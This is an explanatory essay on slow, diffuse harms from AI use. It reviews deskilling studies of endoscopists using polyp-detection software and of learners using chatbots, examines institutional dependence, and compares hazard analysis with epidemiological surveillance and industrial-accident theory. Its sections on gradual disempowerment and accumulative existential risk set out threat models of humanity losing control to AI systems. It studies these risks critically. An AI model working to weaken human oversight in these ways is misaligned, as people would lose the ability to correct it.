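# Slow, diffuse harms from AI deployment: hazard analysis and epidemiological surveillance compared

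## What is a slow, diffuse harm from AI?

A slow, diffuse harm builds up gradually across many people or organisations, with no single event that marks it. Hearing loss among factory workers is an old example. With artificial intelligence, the main candidates are the loss of skills that people no longer practise and the dependence of institutions on systems they cannot do without. Either can happen without a malfunction. People who use a tool that always works as its makers promised may still be less capable after five years than they were at the start.

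In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) borrows a division of AI harms into misuse, accidents and systemic harms. Writing malware with the help of a language model is misuse. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian because of a flaw in the system is an accident. Systemic harms are diffuse changes in the world that emerge from the actions of many agents, rather than from any single agent or acute event. Bales's examples are economic (lower wages, the concentration of wealth), but a widespread loss of skill fits the same description.

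### An endoscopy unit

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel and watches a screen for polyps, which are small growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over years, so the doctor removes them when they are found. Finding them takes attention and practice, since a polyp may be flat, pale or half hidden behind a fold. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the camera's picture during the examination and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor still steers the tube and decides whether the box marks a real growth. If the doctor misses a polyp, the patient hears that the bowel looked clear, and nobody files an incident report because nobody knows that there is anything to report. If cancer appears five years later, a reviewer may judge that the doctor probably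 overlooked a growth, but will struggle to prove that it was there at the time. The hospital can measure the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, but a change in that rate shows only over hundreds of examinations.

The same unit also has ordinary accidents. If the tube tears a patient's bowel wall, the hospital can hold an inquiry because it knows when the injury happened, who was hurt and which doctor was involved. A decline in the doctors' ability to find polyps unaided is much harder to investigate. The software arrives on a known date, but there is no particular day on which a doctor becomes worse. The decline harms a few patients among thousands, and nobody can name them. There is also no obvious culprit, because the manager who bought the software, the company that sold it and the doctor who relaxes a little because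 the box will appear have all behaved sensibly. Theorists of industrial accidents call this pattern drift.

The software's benefits make the harm even harder to detect and correct. Computer-aided detection (CADe) lets doctors become less vigilant, but it also marks polyps they would have missed, so a unit may find more adenomas in total while its doctors find fewer on their own. Removing the software would then mean missing some adenomas. The baseline also changes over time. By the time someone asks how well the doctors would do without CADe, the unit has better cameras and different patients, and half of its staff may have trained with the software and have no earlier performance to compare.

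Harms of this kind attract little technical research. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, ran a keyword search of titles and abstracts from the leading AI conferences. Among some 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to users' cognition or mental health and none on deskilling, a decline in what people can do unaided after relying on a tool. The search would miss work that uses other terms, and it did not cover medical journals, so the count shows neglect by only one research community. Their explanation is partly that anyone can identify a violent or hateful output, whereas damage to a person's thinking is hard to spot early and may need to be measured across many conversations. They offer this as their own interpretation, but it fits the endoscopy unit well.

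### Person, organisation, society

Slow harm can occur at three levels, and evidence about one of them is not automatically evidence about the others.

For individuals, the harm is deskilling. An endoscopist who has worked with computer-aided detection (CADe) for a year may notice less when it is off. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* mentions a study in which clinicians' detection rate during colonoscopy was lower after several months of working with AI.

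An organisation is dependent on a system when it cannot stop using it without serious disruption. The endoscopy unit would become dependent if it planned its appointments around the pace that CADe allows, stopped teaching trainees to search the bowel wall systematically, and lost its older doctors to retirement. If the supplier then withdrew the product, the unit could not run a normal list, even if several of its doctors were still excellent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an incentive that leads to dependence, called anticipatory disinvestment: once a task looks like a candidate for automation, even before it is automated, firms and individuals have less reason to pay for human ability in it, and the resulting shortage of ability makes automation more necessary. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions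 of 272 experts, one respondent feared the same problem on a far larger scale, with society relying so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong.

A society can lose influence over its own institutions. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that gets its revenue from AI profits instead of its citizens' work. Elections continue, but the government has less reason to care what voters want.

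So far, accounts of how the small losses might add up to the large one rest on argument. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity, unlike a company, has no seat of authority, stated objectives or designed control loop. Humanity can therefore lose control through an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which institutions delegate more because human deliberation looks slow and expensive beside an algorithm. People's capacities wither as a result, they can then no longer contest the decisions, and the loss becomes permanent. This is a conjecture about the middle of the century, and any link in the chain might fail. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds competition as another route. Teams of humans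 and AI may produce work that departs from the values of human-only teams and still win on efficiency, in which case a growing share of the economy's work would depart from those values too.

In these accounts, people could also lose influence while remaining as capable as they are today, simply because machines had become cheaper.

### Two accounts of how slow harm could end in catastrophe

That last possibility is the core of what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They claim that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people control them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in their view, is that these systems have always needed people to function. If AI removes that need, deliberate control weakens too.

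Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payment for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, so production follows what people want and can pay for. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions would lose ground to firms that hand them to AI. Wages would then shrink as a share of income, and human wants would have less influence on what the economy produces. In culture, ideas and customs have spread through people, and those that ruined their hosts tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can create, select and pass on cultural material, a harmful ideology no longer needs healthy believers to survive. The state also depends on people, because it needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues describe states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens as a partial preview of what happens when a state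 needs its people less.

They argue that the systems may not keep one another in check, because a repair in one may shift the burden to another. For example, if the state hands out AI-generated wealth to people who no longer earn wages, those people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This can happen without an AI system that seeks power. In the milder version, nobody becomes poorer, and people may not notice their loss of influence because output grows and incomes hold up.

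*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two paths to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the actions of a superintelligent system. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but add up to a large effect. Her illustrative scenario is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and infringement of rights. A cyberattack on power grids across three continents then sets off market crashes, unrest and war, because the institutions that might have contained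 the damage are already weak.

The two accounts often appear together, but they differ on whether the harm ever becomes obvious, which matters for detection. Kasirzadeh describes a loss of resilience that might go unnoticed until it ends in a crash that everyone would notice. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, a crash may never come. The endoscopy unit could fit either account. A software failure might one day expose how out of practice the doctors are, or the software might never fail and the decline might never come to light.

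Critics doubt that things would go so far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a self-described set of very rough notes, argues that if wages vanish, income will flow to the owners of capital, who are human, so power is more likely to concentrate among a few people than to leave human hands altogether. The notes also point out that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, as though people would not resist their own decline. He cites the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters' strikes over AI, but grants that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect.

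Both objections are good reasons to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but they assume that people can see what is happening to them. A weaver knows when he has lost his work to a power loom, but neither a patient with an undetected adenoma nor the doctor knows that there is anything to protest about.

### When a lost skill is a harm

A more basic objection is that people have always handed skills to tools and have mostly gained by it. Few regret that they cannot weave cloth or work out a square root by hand. Kulveit and colleagues accept this about the past, when machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but its user still had to understand what to calculate. They argue that AI can increasingly do both. They may be right, but this shows only that people might not gain from handing skills to AI as they did with earlier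 tools. It does not show which losses are harmful, and they list the difference between helpful augmentation and harmful displacement as an open research question.

One formal attempt at an answer begins by fixing the baseline. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI system and defines the loss at time *t* as

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = V^{\mathrm{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\mathrm{beh}}_t\right]$$

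The first term is the value of what the person could have attained at the outset without an adviser, judged by the goals they had then (*u*₀). The second is the expected value, judged by the same goals, of what happens from time *t* onwards, given the advice and the person's responses to it. Because the first term is fixed at the outset, it does not fall as the person adapts. Good advice raises the second term, so someone who relies heavily on a helpful adviser may show no loss. The model includes a separate measure of what the person can still secure by their own choices, and under the model's assumptions this can shrink while their goals stay the same.

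In endoscopy, too, the number of adenomas a doctor finds with CADe running differs from the number the doctor could find without it. A decline in unaided detection is a harm when somebody still needs that ability and the tool does not supply it. By this test, losing mental arithmetic is mostly not a harm, since calculators are everywhere and seldom wrong. But patients still rely on the doctor's own ability to spot polyps when the software is down, when the doctor moves to a hospital that has none, and when a polyp is of a type that the software recognises poorly, so losing that ability harms them. Somebody must also be able to tell when the software has flagged something wrongly. It matters, too, that the doctor saves effort while the patient bears the risk, and that some skills return after a month of practice while others are lost once the last people able to teach them have left.

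The test is harder to apply to a whole society, because self-government has no measure comparable to the adenoma detection rate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. It acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter, and whose, is a value judgement.

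### Finding the hazards in advance, or watching for change

If slow harms may go unnoticed, somebody has to look for them on purpose, and there are two established ways of looking.

Before a plant or an aircraft goes into service, engineers try to work out how it could hurt people and what would prevent that. Bales likens his reasoning about AI to the way NASA models the risks of a space mission. The analyst asks which failures are plausible enough to deserve attention and does not need to show that any of them will occur. In the endoscopy unit, this would mean asking, before anyone installs CADe, who is responsible for the doctors' unaided skill, how that person would learn that it was slipping, and what they could do about it. The method can prompt action before any patient is harmed, but it depends on the analysts thinking of the right hazard and on someone having the authority to act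 on what they find.

Public health takes the other approach, surveillance, which is the continuous collection and analysis of data on a population in order to act on them. In endoscopy, this would mean tracking detection rates with and without CADe across many hospitals for years. Kasirzadeh proposes a similar system on a larger scale, with a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators track risks to the banking system as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues suggest quantities these bodies might measure, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Surveillance can detect a decline that no analyst foresaw, but only after it has begun and only where someone was already collecting the relevant data.

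## What evidence is there that AI use erodes skill or creates dependence?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres installed computer-aided detection (CADe). The centres were already recording their results when they installed the software at the end of 2021. They belonged to a trial that turned it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept doing about half of their colonoscopies without it. In the unaided procedures, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, the doctors would have found an adenoma in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

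Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged almost 28 years. The researchers excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, they found that the odds of finding an adenoma after the centres introduced CADe were 0.69 times the odds before. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.53 to 0.89.

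The doctors may not have been the only thing that changed at those centres. On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed appointments, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. Adjusting for age and sex deals with part of this problem, but the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

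With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% when it was off and 28.4% before CADe was introduced. Across aided and unaided procedures together, the centres' rate fell from 28.4% to 24.0%. This is also puzzling, because in randomised trials CADe usually raises the rate, by about eight percentage points in a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite. They suggest that these trials may overstate the software's benefit, because doctors in the comparison group were worse at unaided detection after using CADe on other patients. A change in the patients would explain the Polish figures about as well, since it would lower both the aided and unaided rates.

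The fall was also uneven. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062), so the growths they missed were probably mostly small. About two-thirds of the shortfall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, the same rate the men ended up with. This drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high rates to fall back towards the average even when nothing has changed. Or the best detectors may have had the most skill to lose. Five doctors are too few to tell which explanation is right.

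In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign interpretation. Doctors who can count on the software may focus less on watching for polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what a growth is. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only where hospitals fail to preserve doctors' skill at working without the software. The Polish data cannot show whether this interpretation is right, because they do not include even the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

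### What happened when Norwegian clinics took the software away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of that kind. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor did one series without CADe, a second with it, and a third after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

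The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this rate went from 28.3% before CADe to 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio for the last period compared with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six found polyps less often afterwards than before, and three more often. The seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with CADe. Their rate was 36.3% after it was removed, but after adjustment for the patients they saw, this was about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34).

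Both studies could be right. When the Polish doctors worked without CADe, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline might disappear once doctors stop using the software. A short decline would be hard to detect in their study anyway, because the experienced doctors' third series came on average about four months after their second. If a doctor took three weeks to readjust, the later procedures would dilute the poor results from those weeks.

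The two studies also used different measures. The Polish study's ADR includes laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size, whereas the Norwegian study counted only polyps that doctors judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres. If CADe makes doctors careless mainly about tiny growths, the effect would show up only in the Polish measure. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation, although advanced adenomas are too rare for a precise comparison.

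Timing and case mix complicate the results of both the Polish study and the Norwegian trial. The Polish study covered only six months, so doctors had little time to change for other reasons, but screening was suspended during that period. In the much longer Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors did their third series an average of 17 months after their first, so ordinary practice could have made up for any loss of skill. Among the experienced doctors' patients, the share returning for a check after earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0% in the third series. Doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, so this change would have lowered the detection rate slightly and is unlikely to have hidden a decline in skill.

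But the Polish and Norwegian results are closer than the labels "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest. Their intervals overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.76, the bottom of the Norwegian range, would lower a detection rate of 28% to about 23%, while 0.89, the top of the Polish range, would lower it to about 26%. Both studies are therefore compatible with a true decline of two to five percentage points, and even two points would matter for a hospital doing thousands of colonoscopies a year. Dividing the Polish odds ratio by the Norwegian one gives 0.74, with an interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.03, so chance could account for the whole disagreement. This comparison is rough because the studies used different measures, but it shows why the Norwegian trial does not exclude a modest decline.

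### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a Japanese hospital that used CADe for much longer. The hospital installed it in half of the examination rooms, and the study followed the doctors' results from 2021 to 2023. It matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with CADe to 2,356 similar patients from the rooms without it. Doctors whose ADR had been 25% or more at the start kept improving even in the rooms without the software, and those who had started lower stayed about level.

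This is reassuring, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to CADe, which could mask a loss of skill. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the result but notes that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the software on the research team.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying difference in the same data, where doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients in the rooms without CADe and 0.7% in the rooms with it. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura points out that the numbers are small (31 cancers against 16) and that the cancers averaged two centimetres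 across, a size at which software should make little difference. The groups of patients probably differed in ways that the matching had missed. That is plausible, but if unmeasured differences between patients can more than double the cancer rate, they could also have affected the reassuring trend in adenomas.

Evidence about doctors who learn with CADe from the beginning is even thinner. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better results on quality measures among those who had trained with CADe. A meta-analysis of five randomised trials, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that trainees detect more adenomas while the software is running. It does not establish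 how they perform without the software after training, which it calls the priority question for research.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting losses of skill are. That is also a fair judgement of the colonoscopy evidence. A small decline while doctors are using CADe is plausible, but there is little sign so far of a large one that persists after they stop using it.

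### Learning with AI at hand

All but the newest of these doctors were already good at finding polyps when CADe arrived. Most chatbot experiments study people who are still learning a skill, and test whether AI use prevents the skill from forming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) stresses this difference because evidence about novices may not apply to experts. It also distinguishes performance, or how well someone does a task at the time, from learning, or what remains later and under different conditions. AI can improve performance while reducing learning.

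A field experiment in a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), showed both effects. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils did practice exercises, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Only the practice differed between classes. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with textbooks and notes, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that would answer anything they asked, or with a guided tutor, built on the same model, that gave hints.

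During practice, pupils with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with the guided tutor 127% higher. In the exam, the group that had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, a difference of 0.054 from the textbook group's average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Allowing for chance, the loss could have been as small as 3% or as large as 30%. The guided tutor made almost no difference to exam scores.

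Bastani and colleagues tested whether the chatbot harmed learning by teaching mistakes, since it got only about half the practice problems right. They matched each exam question to a similar practice problem and found that pupils did not do clearly worse on questions whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests that many were copying. The guided tutor prevented this by withholding the answer, but teachers had also given it correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, so the experiment does not fully separate the value of hints from the value of accurate help. Pupils with the unrestricted chatbot learned less but did not think they had.

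Adults with some professional experience show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn a Python library that none of them knew. Half the developers completed two coding tasks with an AI assistant and half completed them without one, and then all of them took a quiz on what they had just done. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The widely repeated figure of "17% lower" is a gap of 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports an effect of 0.74 standard deviations, which is large. The developers with AI did not finish significantly faster.

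The developers' scores seemed to depend a great deal on how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. This resembles the difference between the two chatbots in the Turkish school, but the evidence is weaker because the developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

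Two other experiments suggest that the amount of help people use affects how much they learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a study in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could pay for AI help. Those without AI improved by 1.95 points, those offered expensive help by 1.66, and those offered cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with help displacing practice, but the difference between the first and last groups could easily be due to chance. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, describes a study in which students training at a game learned less when they could call up AI help whenever they liked. The gap remained in tests some weeks after the training ended.

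Other results are more encouraging. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, discusses the Turkish experiment alongside a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with AI. The young Polish endoscopists who trained with CADe are another example. Both results are compatible with the harm found elsewhere if people learn from watching a good example but not when the tool does the task for them. A box around a polyp may teach a trainee what to look for, since the trainee still has to steer the endoscope and examine the growth.

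### Less skill or less effort

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Some participants had an AI assistant for about ten minutes before the researchers took it away. Working alone, they then did worse and gave up on problems more often than participants who had never had the assistant.

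Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to do arithmetic. Liu and colleagues propose a likelier explanation, that people come to expect immediate answers and then find working through a problem less worthwhile. Something similar may have happened in Poland, where the doctors had practised for decades and used the software for only a few months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on CADe become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. An endoscopist who has stopped searching the edges of the picture can miss a polyp there that they would still recognise if they looked at it.

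The distinction affects how serious the harm is. If doctors have merely become less attentive, a reminder or a few weeks without the software might restore their performance, which would fit the Norwegian result. If trainees never learn to search the bowel wall for themselves, taking the software away would not give them that skill. Reduced effort could also lead to this more serious loss, because people acquire skills by persisting with things they find hard, and those who give up sooner for years may miss much of that practice. This is still an extrapolation, because the experiment by Liu and colleagues covers only minutes and nobody knows whether the effect accumulates or wears off.

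### Evidence of dependence

Dependence shows when people try to stop using a tool, and the Norwegian trial took CADe away from working clinics after several months of use. Detection rates held up among the experienced doctors, so by this measure they did not depend on the software. But everyone knew that the removal was coming, so the clinics had no reason to reorganise around CADe. The result might differ at a hospital that had used it for ten years and trained all its younger doctors on it.

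For individuals, some of the most suggestive evidence comes from interviews with the students who trained at a game. They said they knew that asking for help too often would hurt their learning, but they asked anyway when they met a difficult position. Knowledge at Wharton quotes one student who understood that asking for help would not win games against people later. Warning users about deskilling may therefore do little by itself, at least while help is so easy to get.

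*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports 13 interviews with junior software developers. Most thought that they learned more shallowly with AI than they would have by reading and trial and error, and one sometimes felt that "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". In 12 of the interviews, developers no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or choice of library, because the AI had already answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and system design. This could just spare senior staff some tedious questions, but it could also mean that fewer people practise explaining the basics, which would make a firm more dependent on AI even if each of its developers were content. Thirteen interviews are not enough to establish either effect, and the developers could not know how much they would have learned without AI.

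*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures measure concern and are weak evidence of how much skill anyone has lost. People can also fail to notice a loss, as the Turkish pupils did.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot differs from needing one for work. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. However, participants chose how much to use it, so the link with loneliness may arise partly because lonely people use chatbots more. To test whether heavy use causes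 loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of use, or follow people for long enough to see which came first.

### Short exposures and older models

The table shows how long the people in the main studies of skill used AI, and when researchers tested them without it.

| Study | Time with AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months | On days with CADe off, while use continued on other days |
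| Pedersen and colleagues | 69 to 312 procedures per doctor | In the months after removal |
| Okumura and colleagues | Three years | In rooms without CADe, while use continued in others |
| Bastani and colleagues | The practice part of four lessons | Later in the same lesson |
| Shen and Tamkin | Two coding tasks | Within minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | About ten minutes | Straight afterwards |

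None of these studies followed people through several years of reliance on AI and then took it away, which is the situation that worries people most. The Japanese doctors used AI for years but never had to give it up, while the Norwegian doctors gave it up after only months of use. The laboratory and classroom experiments, with rare exceptions such as the follow-up of the game players, tested people too soon to show whether lower performance was temporary or lasting.

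AI models have also improved since the older experiments. In 2023, GPT-4 got half of a school's mathematics problems wrong, which gave pupils some reason to check its work. Current models give them far less reason. Better models could therefore make people rely on them more, but could also make losing a skill less harmful, because the tool would fail less often. The older experiments cannot show which effect is larger. They also do not cover AI agents that carry out a whole task while the user does something else, which gives the user even less practice than a chatbot that supplies one answer at a time.

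*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that usage records come mostly from skilled workers and show what they do with AI, whereas controlled studies mostly test students and novices. More usage data alone will therefore not show whether skilled workers are losing skill. Someone has to observe them working without AI, and employers have little reason to arrange this when AI makes the work faster or better. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately and to schedule periods when the software is off. The Polish researchers could detect a decline only because a trial had already set aside days without AI for another purpose.

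## How do theories of industrial accidents explain gradual decline?

Investigators usually explain an accident by tracing a chain of events back from the damage. In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives the example of a driver who brakes when an object appears in front of the car, then skids and hits a tree. None of these events would have happened without the one before it, so preventing any of them would have prevented the crash. Leveson finds that such chains work best when a physical part has failed. They leave out feedback, in which a result influences its own cause, and investigators have to decide for themselves how many earlier events to include.

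Nobody can trace an endoscopist's loss of skill in this way. It follows hundreds of ordinary colonoscopies done with the software on. Removing any one of them would not change the decline, so none counts as a link in a chain of events.

The psychologist James Reason offered a well-known refinement, the Swiss cheese model, in which an organisation's defences are slices of cheese, their weaknesses are holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Leveson regards this as a variant of the event chain. Safety scientists often call it an "epidemiological" model because Reason likened hidden weaknesses in an organisation, such as a poor maintenance policy, to pathogens that live in a body until something sets off an illness. The name is confusing because the model explains how one accident got through one organisation's defences, whereas epidemiological surveillance monitors the health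 of a population by counting cases and comparing groups of people.

The Swiss cheese model also explains little about slow harm. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, points out that it locates the holes in defences after an accident but does not model how they grew. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, the model also assumes that failure is random. But if everyone in an organisation is under pressure to save time, its defences will tend to weaken together.

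### Three boundaries

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) tries to model that pressure directly. One of his cases is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. People in separate departments had let the ship carry excess passengers and cargo, moved it to a route that required a different docking procedure, and put its crew under time pressure. Each was trying to run one part of the business cheaply, and none could see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen argues that if one event had not set off the accident, another probably would have later.

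Rasmussen describes a space in which people can work, rather than a chain of events. The space has three boundaries. An organisation crosses the boundary of economic failure if costs rise too far, and the boundary of unacceptable workload if the job becomes too demanding. The third is the boundary of safe performance. Within this space, people can choose how they do the job, and they keep varying it. Rasmussen compares this variation to the random motion of molecules in a gas.

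But over time the variations add up to movement in one direction. Managers try to avoid economic failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff try to avoid overload by finding easier ways to work. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only while somebody keeps the campaigns going.

Hazardous plants have several layers of defence, so when someone neglects one of them, nothing visible happens. People therefore don't see that they are approaching the safety boundary, though they could stop in time if they did. How much one person can safely neglect also depends on what others have already neglected.

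In the endoscopy unit, the manager wants more colonoscopies per day and the doctors want less tiring ones, and CADe can help with both. If a doctor pays less attention to the edges of the picture, the software will usually mark any polyp there, so nobody notices that one of the two defences has weakened. The manager may have accepted software that is poor at recognising flat polyps because the doctors are so experienced. Each decision is reasonable as long as the other defence holds.

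Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help much, because people tend to adapt and use them up. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. In the unit, this would mean showing doctors how well they detect adenomas without the software.

### Small steps that come to look normal

Dekker calls the movement towards the boundary "drift into failure", and illustrates it with Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000. A nut travelling along a screw set the angle of the aircraft's horizontal tail. Without enough grease, the nut's thread would wear away. In the 1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval had reached 700 hours by 1985, and later rose to 1,000, 1,200 and 1,600. In 1996 it became eight months, or about 2,550 hours for this airline. Committees of regulators, manufacturers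 and airlines shaped the maintenance standards, and Dekker finds that each extension made sense to the people who decided on it.

He attributes the drift to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can count the hours it saves as soon as it extends an interval, but it has no comparable measure of the safety it gives up. Each uneventful flight then looks like evidence that the change was safe, and the new interval becomes the starting point for the next extension.

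Incident reports did not reveal the problem, because people report departures from normal work and normal work had changed. Mechanics often greased the screw outdoors at night, through openings barely large enough for a hand. They had no reason to report this because it was routine. An endoscopist who glances less often at the corners of the screen has even less to report, and may not notice the change.

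The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described a similar process at NASA in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and called it the normalisation of deviance. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles had come home safely, so engineers and managers studied it and judged the risk acceptable. As the damage recurred, they came to expect it and no longer saw it as a warning. In Vaughan's account, they were following NASA's own review procedures and did not think they were taking chances.

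Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, see the same mechanisms in the companies that build AI. Drawing on Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they argue that an organisation can complete every safety process it has and still cause a catastrophe. They focus on developers, but a hospital could have the same problem if it checked that its software worked as promised but never checked the doctors.

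Success can also weaken safety oversight. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe several recurring patterns of this kind, or "archetypes", including complacency. Close oversight lowers the accident rate, so managers come to see it as a needless expense and cut it. Accidents do not increase at once, so the cut seems justified, and when they do increase, the link to the cut is hard to see. NASA built one of the best safety programmes of its time after a launch-pad fire in 1967. Nearly two decades later, the official inquiry into the Challenger accident found that the agency had reduced its safety staff's role because it had come to regard shuttle flights as routine.

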